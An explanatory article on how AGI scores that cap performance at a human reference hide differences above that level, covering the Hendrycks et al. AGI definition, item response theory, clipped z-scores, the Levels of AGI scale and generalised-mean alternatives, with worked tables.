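# Ceiling effects in AGI scores capped at human-level performance

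## Scores that count human performance as 100 percent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth of mental ability that people have, rather than one that only plays chess or transcribes speech. Researchers have never agreed on exactly what would qualify. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, some people define AGI by performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), others by a system's internal workings, its economic impact, or "vibes". People can therefore disagree about whether a system is AGI even when they agree on everything it does.

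One solution is to choose a human standard, test the AI system across the same range of abilities, and set the human standard equal to 100 percent. The resulting AGI score is a single percentage that summarises the system's abilities, with 100 percent standing for human-level general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, develops this idea in detail. Hendrycks is at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and his 32 co-authors include computer scientists and a psychometrician, a specialist in measuring mental abilities. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The score is meant to capture both the breadth and the depth of a system's abilities.

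### Ten domains, ten points each

The framework is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory divides ability into broad areas, such as reasoning or visual processing, each containing narrower skills. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt these areas into ten domains, make each worth up to 10 points, and add up the scores.

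Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately weight every domain equally, so the total reflects breadth. In people, tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems predict performance on many other mental tests, which would be an argument for giving reasoning extra weight. The weights are equal because nobody knows whether that link holds in AI systems.

They graded two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT:

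| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts familiar to most well-educated people | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | 2 | 4 |
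| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent and accurate recall of stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Analysing and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Working with speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

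The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58 percent, a figure readers may still find in sources such as AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, the project's own site still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and scores for newer models do not seem to exist elsewhere, so the table illustrates the method well but is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

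How does a domain arrive at a number like 7? On-the-spot reasoning has five subtests, each with its own allotment of points and its own pass mark:

| Subtest | Points | Pass mark | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86 percent on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Raven's matrices (find the rule behind a pattern), in words for 2 points and in pictures for 2: one point from the 50th human percentile, both from the 90th | 2 |
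| Theory of mind | 2 | 87.5 percent on FANToM and 85.4 percent on ToMBench, which test reasoning about what other people believe | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 90 percent on each of two planning benchmarks | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the sorting rule changes without warning | 0 |

GPT-4 earned nothing on any of the five. GPT-5 dropped two points on induction and one on adaptation. The induction loss probably has more to do with eyesight than with logic. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that models do worse than most people when they see Raven's puzzles as pictures, while the top models score 15 to 40 points better, and beat most people, when the same puzzles arrive as text. (Adam Khoja is one of the paper's co-authors.)

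The pass marks leave graders some room for judgment. A model that reaches 86 percent on the logic questions earns the deduction points, provided that further checks rule out memorised answers. For theory of mind, the listed marks are necessary, but a grader may decide they are not enough. Hendrycks and colleagues define the score by tasks and treat existing datasets as supporting evidence, because a dataset rarely covers the whole ability it is meant to test and because AI companies sometimes train on material very close to the test questions. They expect other people to do their own grading, and the framework allows two careful graders to publish different totals for the same model.

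The points also come in coarse steps. Four of the ten points for memory retrieval depend on avoiding hallucinations (invented facts stated with confidence), and a model earns them only if it hallucinates on less than 5 percent of the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30 percent, according to Khoja and Hiscott, and got zero. A model that hallucinated on 6 percent would also get zero, though users would easily notice the difference between the two.

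A system that reaches the 90th human percentile on the verbal Raven's puzzles earns both points, the same score as a system better than every person who has ever taken the test. A cap is a scoring rule that gives no credit above a fixed level. The subtests are capped, no domain can contribute more than 10 points, and the total cannot exceed 100.

### Whose performance is 100 percent

The human reference is the person or group whose performance a scoring system sets equal to 100 percent. The choice of reference largely determines what the score means. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues about AGI definitions in general that "better than a human" cannot be scored until someone specifies which human and at what, and that the median adult, the well-educated adult, the domain expert and the whole human population all give different thresholds.

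Here the reference is nominally the well-educated adult, but the standard varies between subtests. The speed tests use the average performance of such adults. The knowledge tests in subjects such as chemistry require the top grade on Advanced Placement exams, which American students take for college credit. That grade often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of the people who take them. Raven's matrices require the 90th percentile for full marks. For speech recognition, the standard is a measured human error rate.

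Hendrycks and colleagues write that a score of 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered all the tested dimensions, and that a college degree alone would not bring someone to that level. Few people would score 100 percent. Someone who is excellent at chemistry but has an ordinary memory for faces and no ear for rhythm would lose points.

The framework measures AI against an individual human, not against the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people. A system that knew as much law as a good lawyer, as much medicine as a good doctor and as much engineering as a good engineer would know far more than any one person, but it would still score at most ten points in the general knowledge domain.

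The score also doesn't measure economic value or job replacement. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They distinguish AGI from AI that makes human labour obsolete, from superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains), and from several dangerous kinds of AI that might arrive before AGI.

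### The total and the profile

A system's profile is the list of its scores in each domain. Researchers call GPT-5's profile jagged because its strengths and weaknesses do not follow the usual human pattern. It gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories.

The zero reflects a real weakness. The tests of memory storage present something new, such as a few invented people with names and hobbies, and then ask about it after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, in a fresh session with search tools switched off. The fresh session prevents models from appearing to remember by keeping a very long text in working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one domain to compensate for a weakness in another. This one takes a lot of computation and fails on work that needs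 days or weeks of accumulated context.

"A Definition of AGI" warns that its total score, included for convenience, could mislead. A system could have a 90 percent AGI score with zero for memory storage and full marks in the other nine domains. It would look nearly finished but have a form of amnesia. The paper recommends publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

The weights are a second reason for caution. Hendrycks and colleagues describe theirs as one of many possible configurations. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57 to about 51. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that the battery leaves out bodily skill, that its examples are in English and assume a particular culture, and that its knowledge tests cover only some subjects.

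Aguilera Briones assessed how well this definition and several rivals would serve as public standards for settling claims about AGI. He gave it high marks for being testable, requiring breadth and naming its reference group, though the last mark seems a little generous given how much the standard varies between subtests. He gave it only a middling mark for stability over time, since the weighting, the rule for combining domains and the adaptation of human tests to machines all still depend on someone's judgment. He also questions whether an item that measures memory or reasoning in a person measures the same thing in a machine, which a century of human testing cannot settle. He did all the scoring himself and says that independent raters still need to try the procedure, so his marks are best read as one informed opinion.

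### Why attach obligations to such a number

A trigger is a stated condition that, once met, brings an obligation into force, such as a safeguard, a review or a pause. Many proposals for governing advanced AI concern what should happen when systems become about as capable as people, but a regulator can't enforce a condition worded that way. "An AGI score of 95 percent" is an attractive alternative because it fits into one line of a statute, means the same thing for every company, and lets outsiders check the claim. Governments can also watch scores approach the threshold. This is part of IEEE Spectrum's case for measuring progress, because benchmarks help people shape regulations and social norms before the disruption comes.

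Calling a system AGI already has real consequences, even if its score does not. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership on October 28, 2025, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology, including the right to use it first in products, until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The revised agreement also required an independent expert panel to verify OpenAI's declaration. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and Aguilera Briones points out that this wording leaves the boundaries of occupation, quality and cost undefined. A published test with stated pass marks looks like an improvement on such a loose definition.

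It is less clear whether the score would make a good trigger for safety measures. Aguilera Briones distinguishes two purposes for a definition of AGI. A definition meant to settle disputes has to avoid false alarms, because contracts and legal duties depend on it. A definition meant to trigger protective action should apply early, even if that means some false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues built their score to measure the distance to human-level AI, so it won't necessarily change when the level of danger changes.

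Khoja and Hiscott likewise advise judging how close a system is to AGI by where it falls short, setting aside the areas where it already matches or exceeds people. This is a sensible way to measure the remaining gap, but the gap may close soon. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

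Models keep improving in areas where they already exceed human performance, but a capped score doesn't reflect this. GPT-5 earned three of ten points for speed, one each for reading, writing and arithmetic. Khoja and Hiscott describe it as much faster than humans at all three. A model that only matched an average well-educated adult at these tasks would also get three points, and so would a successor ten times faster than GPT-5, unless it also improved at the slower tasks, such as reacting to images or moving a mouse. What happens to the score when a system passes the human reference in one domain, and eventually in all ten?

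## How a score stops rising at the human level

Once a system passes the human reference in a domain, further improvement there doesn't raise its score. Once it passes the reference in all ten domains, the total stays at 100 percent, however good its successors become. Psychometricians, who long ago found the same problem in school exams and IQ tests, call it a ceiling effect. A test can't show differences between test-takers whose ability lies above what its highest score can measure. If half the class gets full marks, the teacher knows that those pupils have learned the material but can't tell which of them is best.

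AI researchers more often talk about saturation, which occurs when the best systems score at or near the maximum on a test. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) count it among the main problems of language model testing, because leading models often solve most of a benchmark quickly. A test has a ceiling from the day it comes out, but it becomes saturated only later, when systems are good enough to reach that ceiling.

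### Four ways to flatten a score

The simplest cause is a clipping rule. The scorer divides the system's result by the human result to get a ratio x, then records the smaller of x and 1, written min(x, 1). A system that does 80 percent as well as the human reference gets 0.8, but one that does 30 percent better gets 1, the same score as one that does thirty times better. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, caps the score on each level of each game.

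Like clipping, a pass mark stops a score from rising at the top, but it also hides differences below the mark. A clipped score rises steadily until it reaches the human reference, while a score with a pass mark stays at zero until the mark is reached and then jumps. Mathematics in the AGI score works like this. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a later model that solved open research problems would score no higher.

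A score can stop rising because the test has no harder questions, even if nobody has imposed a limit. An accountant and a mathematical prodigy will both get full marks on a page of two-digit sums. The AGI score's mathematics domain is limited in this way as well as by its pass marks, since its hardest subject is calculus.

The last cause is ranking a system among people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. That percentage can't go above 100, so a chess program that narrowly beats the world champion gets the same score as a second program that beats the first one in every game.

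How to recover the lost differences depends on what caused the ceiling. Clipping rules, pass marks and human ranks discard information after the test is over, so publishing the raw results may be enough to recover it. A test that was too easy never collected the information, so someone has to write harder questions and run the test again.

### When the questions run out

Item response theory, a set of statistical models that testing bodies use to design and score exams, explains precisely why easy questions stop being useful. It puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test questions, called items, on the same scale, so a person's ability can be, for example, two units above an item's difficulty.

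Hofmann and colleagues use a version called the two-parameter logistic model. It gives the chance P that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, that chance is exactly one half. As ability rises above difficulty, the chance approaches 1 and the curve flattens.

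The amount that one answer reveals about ability is the item information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, a 2026 paper on choosing test questions for language models, notes that the information a question provides peaks when P, the probability of a correct answer, is 0.5 and approaches zero as the outcome becomes nearly certain. When a, the question's discrimination, is 1, the question yields 0.25 units of information about a test-taker whose ability equals its difficulty. For a test-taker five units more able, P is about 0.993 and the question yields about 0.0066 units. It would take about 38 questions this easy to provide as much information as one well-matched question.

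The table shows what this does to a test of 100 equally difficult items, each with a discrimination of 1. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in the ability estimate, and equals one divided by the square root of the total information.

| Ability above difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Expected score out of 100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
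| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 73 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 95 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 99.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 99.8 | 2.0 |

When a system's ability is near the difficulty of the items, a one-unit gain in ability adds 23 correct answers. The same gain from five to six units above that difficulty adds less than half a correct answer on average, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

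In this example, a test-taker whose ability is five units above the items' difficulty has about an even chance of getting all 100 right. A perfect score puts no upper limit on ability, because the formula fits the results ever better as θ rises. Hofmann and colleagues get a finite estimate by combining the answers with a prior assumption about which abilities are likely. This technique is standard and sensible, but after a perfect score the upper end of the estimate comes from the assumption.

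More discriminating questions do not solve the ceiling effect, because they separate test-takers very well near one ability level but hardly at all elsewhere. An item with a discrimination of 2 yields four times as much information at its own difficulty as an item with a discrimination of 1, but only about 0.0002 units of information when the test-taker's ability is five units above that difficulty.

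Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model whose ability on HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, rises steadily from −7 to +7 during training. The most informative questions were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. They therefore recommend adaptive testing, which picks each new question to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. A strong model then gets hard questions early instead of spending time on easy ones.

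One study tried adaptive testing on six language models at many points during training, using six benchmarks. It measured saturation by how consistently scores rose as training went on, with 1 meaning that they never changed direction. With ten questions per benchmark, adaptive testing scored 0.76 and a rival method 0.48. With 460 questions, the gap was smaller, 0.97 against 0.88. So part of what looks like a ceiling comes from poor use of existing questions. But most of the models were fairly small, and the benchmarks still had questions hard enough for them. Adaptive testing can't help when a model can already answer the hardest questions in the bank.

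*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports the share of benchmark items that provide almost no information (less than 0.0001) at five ability levels, from the weakest model in the data to the strongest. The share is largest at the two ends, which is a problem because people mostly use benchmarks to compare the strongest models. Some of this loss of information occurs because the usual calculation treats each item's difficulty as exactly known. Averaging over a range of plausible difficulties largely avoids this and better estimates how much information an item might provide, but it doesn't make the item harder.

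The practical ceiling can also be lower than 100 percent. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answers in the key. If the key is wrong for three questions in a hundred, a system that answers everything correctly will score 97 percent, and a system that scores 99 percent has probably learned some of the key's wrong answers.

### A scale with some room above the average

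A cap can sit above the human reference. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a scale that continues some distance above it. They want a standard way to describe how uneven a system's abilities are.

Their method starts with a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the system's result and the human average:

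z = (x − μ) / σ

The score z = (x − μ)/σ is the number of standard deviations by which the system's result, x, is above or below the human average, μ. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely people's results spread around that average. The score is then clipped to stay between −C and C. If C = 3, for example, systems four and ten standard deviations above the human average both get a 3.

Without the clip, a task on which machines vastly outperform people could outweigh everything else in the profile. If nobody can do a task, every person scores zero, σ is zero, and any system with some success has an infinite z-score. Clipping reduces that score to 3, whether the system does the task well or barely. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which on a bell curve would make C 2.3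 or 3.1.

The paper illustrates the method with two Google models from 2025 and two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. The first four columns of numbers below come from the paper, and the last applies its formula to a perfect score.

| Benchmark | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Perfect paper |
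|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 of 15 | 3.5 | 1.99 | 2.29 | 2.50 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2 percent | 22.8 | −1.02 | 0.47 | 1.57 |

The scale is clipped at three standard deviations, but no system can score that high on either test. A perfect result scores 2.5 in mathematics and about 1.6 in visual reasoning. A score of 3 would require almost 17 correct answers on the 15-question mathematics competition, or solving 133 percent of the visual reasoning puzzles. When a score has several ceilings, only the lowest one limits it. A clip at the 99th percentile would limit scores in mathematics, at about 14.3 correct answers, just above Gemini 3 Pro's 14.25.

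The extra room above the human average is still useful because it lets the z-scores distinguish the two models. Both got more than twice the human average on AIME, so a rule that clipped scores at the average would give each of them a 1.

Unequal ceilings also distort comparisons between domains. Morris and colleagues measure unevenness with a jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a system's clipped z-scores. An index of zero means the system is equally far above or below people on every task. A system with perfect scores on both of these tests would have an index of 0.47. It would look better at mathematics than at visual puzzles only because the mathematics test leaves more room above its human average.

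The index for the two real models fell from 1.50 to 0.91, which Morris and colleagues interpret as Gemini becoming smoother, with visual reasoning improving more than mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have gained at most half a standard deviation in mathematics, and about two and a half in visual reasoning. The ceiling doesn't account for the whole change, because Gemini 3 Pro's index would have been about 1.0 even with a perfect AIME score. But nobody can tell from these figures whether mathematical ability grew more slowly or the test had less room to register its growth. The example uses only two tasks, and Morris and colleagues offer it to illustrate the method, not to endorse the benchmarks.

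The human data have a ceiling effect too, because the best human solvers solve every puzzle, just as the best machines will. Morris and colleagues convert z-scores into percentiles, which assumes that human results follow a bell curve. On ARC-AGI-1, where people average 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8, a bell curve would put about 6 percent of people above 100 percent, which is impossible.

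### Which humans set the ceiling

The two rows of that table use different groups of people as the human baseline. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME average as an expert average, while the ARC-AGI-1 average represents people in general. They consider both choices legitimate. A representative sample of adults is easier to obtain, but experts are a more useful comparison for work such as cybersecurity, where what matters in practice is whether a system can match the people who do the job.

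The choice has large effects. Suppose a scorer took the ARC-AGI-1 results, set some human performance equal to 100 percent, and clipped everything above it:

| Performance that counts as 100 percent | Gemini 2.5 Pro (raw score 41) | Gemini 3 Pro (raw score 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Average person (64.2) | 64 | 100 |
| Person one standard deviation above average (87) | 47 | 86 |
| All puzzles solved (100) | 41 | 75 |

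Depending on the reference, Gemini 3 Pro has either reached the maximum score or is 25 percentage points short of it. If the reference is the average person, every later model would tie with Gemini 3 Pro, and improving from 75 percent to 100 percent on the test would not change the capped score.

Proposed definitions of AGI set the human level in very different places. *From AGI to ASI* (Google DeepMind, 2026) takes roughly the median human as its standard and expects the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks already. This follows from combining a low standard with uneven abilities, since a system will hit the ceiling in most domains long before it reaches the standard in its weakest one. Hendrycks and colleagues use a higher standard, the well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, want a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished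 secondary school. They argue that real-world tasks need knowledge and skills that people usually develop through formal education.

A vague definition gives developers some freedom here. Aguilera Briones points out that definitions such as "better than humans at most tasks" leave the person making the claim to choose the tests and the success condition. That person could also choose the reference group. A company that wants to announce AGI early could compare its system with average adults, while a company whose contracts make AGI expensive could insist on a comparison with experts.

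The best-known scale with several human reference points is "Levels of AGI", which *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a common language for discussing progress. The scale sorts systems by performance and, separately, by whether they are narrow or general. Meredith Ringel Morris led both this work and the later proposal on jaggedness.

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
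|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
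| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100 percent of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English. How hard a level is to reach therefore depends on how rare the skill is. The 50th percentile for simple arithmetic is an ordinary adult, but the 50th percentile for proving theorems would presumably be a working mathematician. Two systems could both be "Competent" at different tasks even if only one of them did something most people find difficult.

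Using several levels delays the ceiling effect. A score capped at the median skilled adult would be the same for Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Stockfish, a much stronger modern chess program. *Levels of AGI* places them at different levels. But its top level, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises as "outperforms 100% of humans", has no upper limit. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces the original table, lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at this level with two game-playing programs. The level doesn't show how far each program exceeds human performance, and a program that beat Stockfish in every game would also be at Level 5.

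Burnell and colleagues replace the levels with a continuous position in the human distribution. They propose testing people and AI systems on the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools, in ten areas including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition. For each area, they would calculate the share of people the system beats. A system above the median in all ten areas matches at least half of the human sample in each, while one at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone.

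Burnell and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, which would require the system to equal or beat the best person in the sample. However, the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, and the maximum depends on how many people took part. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. "Better than every human tested" is therefore an easier standard to meet in a small study than in a large one, even if both recruit from the same population. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability, and they would want more evidence before drawing conclusions from a perfect set of percentiles.

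Some abilities have no distribution of human scores because people lack them. Burnell and colleagues give the examples of perceiving the world through lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and generating images directly. A percentile score would rank even the crudest lidar system above everyone.

The highest reference in use is a group of people. ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the visual puzzles above, has a listed human score of 100 percent. The organisers kept a puzzle only if at least two people in their test group had solved it, so the 100 percent is the group's combined result, and a typical member solved fewer. If ten people each solved a random 60 percent of a large set of puzzles, about 99.8 percent of the puzzles would be solved by at least two people. The gap between the group and its members would be smaller with real puzzles, because those that are hard for one person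 tend to be hard for others too, but it would still exist.

Readers who mistake the panel's 100 percent for an ordinary person's score will underestimate any system they compare with it. A system that scored 80 percent might already be better at these puzzles than most people. Headroom is the range above the human reference that a test can still measure. The panel standard sets the ceiling as high as possible, but it leaves no headroom because the panel's score is also the maximum score. On ARC-AGI-1, an average-person reference leaves almost 36 points of headroom, and a scoring rule can either count them or discard them by capping scores at the human level.

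## Which systems a capped total cannot tell apart

Suppose a scorer applies the clipping rule min(x, 1) in each of n domains, where x is the system's result divided by the human reference's. The capped total S is the average of the clipped ratios, times 100:

S = (100/n) × Σ min(xᵢ, 1)

Here xᵢ is the ratio for domain i, and Σ adds up all n values. With ten domains, each can contribute up to 10 points, as in the AGI score. The real AGI score rises in steps because its subtests have pass marks, but it also stops rising at the cap.

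S is 100 only if every domain reaches the human reference, because no clipped ratio can exceed 1 and n of them add up to n only if each equals 1. Gains above the reference never change S, because min(x, 1) is 1 for every x of at least 1. Both results also hold for unequal weights, if every weight is positive. With ten equally weighted domains, a system that scores 0.9 times the human reference in one domain and 1,000 times the reference in the other nine has an S of 99.

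Subtracting S from 100 shows what the total actually measures:

100 − S = (100/n) × Σ max(1 − xᵢ, 0)

The right-hand side depends only on the total shortfall, so two systems with the same total get the same score, however much they differ in the domains where they have no shortfall.

This limits what a reader can infer from a total. With ten domains worth 10 points each, a system that scores 75 has lost 25 points, so at least three domains must be below the human reference. The other seven could be far above it, or all ten could be a little below. A score of 95 means that no domain is below half the human level, but at 90 the weakest domain could be at zero, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' amnesia example. GPT-5 scored 57 with full marks in two domains, but a system with full marks in five could have the same total.

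### Five profiles

The five systems below are hypothetical. Each is scored on ten equally weighted domains. The uncapped mean is the average of the ratios, times 100.

| Profile | Ratios to the human reference | Capped total | Uncapped mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten at 1 | 100 | 100 |
| B | All ten at 5 | 100 | 500 |
| C | Five at 10, five at 0.5 | 75 | 525 |
| D | All ten at 0.75 | 75 | 75 |
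| E | Five at 1.5, five at 0.5 | 75 | 100 |

Under a strict cap, a jagged superhuman system that falls short of human level in any domain scores lower than one at human level in everything, although people often say the two can get the same score. C is ten times better than the human reference in half its domains, but it scores 25 points less than A. It ties with D, which is mediocre at everything, and with E, whose strengths are much more modest. The only system here that ties with A is B, which isn't jagged.

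The tie people have in mind, between A and E, comes from uncapped averaging. E's five strong domains exceed the human reference by exactly as much as its five weak ones fall short, so both systems have an uncapped mean of 100. Uncapped averaging also ranks C above B, even though B beats the reference in every domain and C scores half the reference level in five.

A capped total hides performance above the reference and, because it is still an average, also hides weak domains. A strong domain can compensate for a weak one, but only with its performance up to the reference. That is why C and E, with five domains at full marks and five at half marks, tie with D.

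Moving the human reference replaces one tie with another. Suppose the scorer switches from an ordinary adult to an expert who does exactly twice as well in every domain. All the ratios halve, and the capped totals become:

| Profile | Capped total, adult reference | Capped total, expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 |
| B | 100 | 100 |
| C | 75 | 62.5 |
| D | 75 | 37.5 |
| E | 75 | 50 |

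The higher reference separates A from B and C from E. But A and E are now below the reference in every domain, so the cap doesn't affect them and their totals are plain averages. Both score 50, although E is three times as strong in some domains as in others. A capped total can give a jagged system and a uniform one the same score, but they can tie at 100 only if the jagged system has no domain below the reference.

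Changing the domain weights would break some of these ties but not others. If the scorer gave C's five strong domains 60 percent of the weight, C would score 80 and D would still score 75. A and B would tie under any weights. So would C and E if they are strong in the same five domains, because their clipped results would then be identical.

Publishing the profile of domain scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would distinguish C from D but not A from B. It would restore the detail lost in averaging by showing five domains at 10 points and five at 5 for C, and all ten at 7.5 for D. A and B would still both show ten domains at 10 points, and only uncapped results could recover the difference that capping removes.

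Most accounts of advanced AI treat the difference between A and B as large. *From AGI to ASI* requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts. A system that matched experts in every field without exceeding them would fall between AGI and superintelligence. An AGI score that uses an individual well-educated adult as its reference could give all three kinds of system a score of 100.

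C is an exaggerated case, but real systems share some of its unevenness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current AI as narrower than well-educated people overall but "far smarter on some specific tasks". They also note that abilities depend on one another. Understanding a film, for example, takes hearing, vision and working memory, so a serious weakness in one domain tends to lower results in others. This makes a clean split between ten times human and half human less likely, but it doesn't rule out milder unevenness, such as GPT-5's.

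### Stricter averages under the same cap

One response to compensation is to use an average that penalises weak domains more heavily. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system with severe deficiencies in essential abilities isn't general, however good its average looks. He proposes replacing the plain average with a family of averages called generalised means:

AGIₚ = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

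Here sᵢ is the system's score in domain i, from 0 to 100. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. The value of p controls how much high scores can compensate for low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. For scores of 100 and 50, the arithmetic mean is 75 and the harmonic mean is about 67. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the score of the weakest domain.

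Fourati considers the minimum too crude, because it changes only when the weakest domain improves. His measure averages AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. The table lists his results for the two GPT models, then results from the same formulas for the invented profiles.

| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | C and E | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
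| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 27 | 58 | 75 | 75 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 | 73 | 75 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0 | 16 | 71 | 75 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 75 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0 | 0 | 67 | 75 |
| Area measure | 7 | 24 | 71 | 75 |

(GPT-5 has 58 here because Fourati used the domain scores from the first version of the AGI paper.)

As intended, the area measure breaks the tie between uneven and uniform systems, and it lowers GPT-5's score from more than half of the human-level score to less than a quarter of it. But the inputs still stop at 100, so B scores 100 on every row, like A, and C still ties with E. Oddly, the stricter average also moves C, which is ten times better than people in five domains, below D, which doesn't match people in any.

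This follows from Fourati's aim of measuring balanced competence. He regards isolated peaks as a distraction, which is reasonable for judging generality, but measuring how powerful a system is at its best requires a different metric.

Removing the cap shows which losses come from the inputs and which from the average:

| Profile | Uncapped arithmetic mean | Uncapped geometric mean | Uncapped harmonic mean |
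|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| C | 525 | 224 | 95 |
| D | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| E | 100 | 87 | 75 |

The geometric mean gives all five profiles different scores, but this is partly luck, since any single number can give different profiles the same score. The harmonic mean puts C just below A. Because five of C's domains are at half the human level, its score would stay below 100 even if the other five were a million times better than human. An average that penalizes weak domains heavily enough therefore limits the total even without a cap.

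### How much depends on a zero

GPT-5's score of 24 should be read with care because it depends on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 got zero for long-term memory storage, which makes its true geometric mean zero and would require dividing by zero to calculate its harmonic mean. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive floor, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence.

The choice of floor has a large effect. The published geometric mean of 16 corresponds to a floor of one millionth of full marks. A floor of one millionth of a percentage point, which is the literal reading of the formula when scores run from 0 to 100, would give about 10, and a floor of 1 percent would give 39. The 1 percent floor would also raise the area measure from 24 to about 36, although nobody could distinguish 0 from 1 percent in a domain that awards whole points.

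Fourati also simulates a future model that scores 30 for memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. The arithmetic mean rises by three points, to 61, while the area measure rises from 24 to about 55, again using his formula. He interprets such jumps as evidence that fixing a bottleneck brings disproportionate gains in coherence. But some of the increase occurs because memory storage no longer scores zero. When any domain is at zero, negative values of p, which make up half of the range, add almost nothing to the area. They contribute less than one of GPT-5's 24 points.

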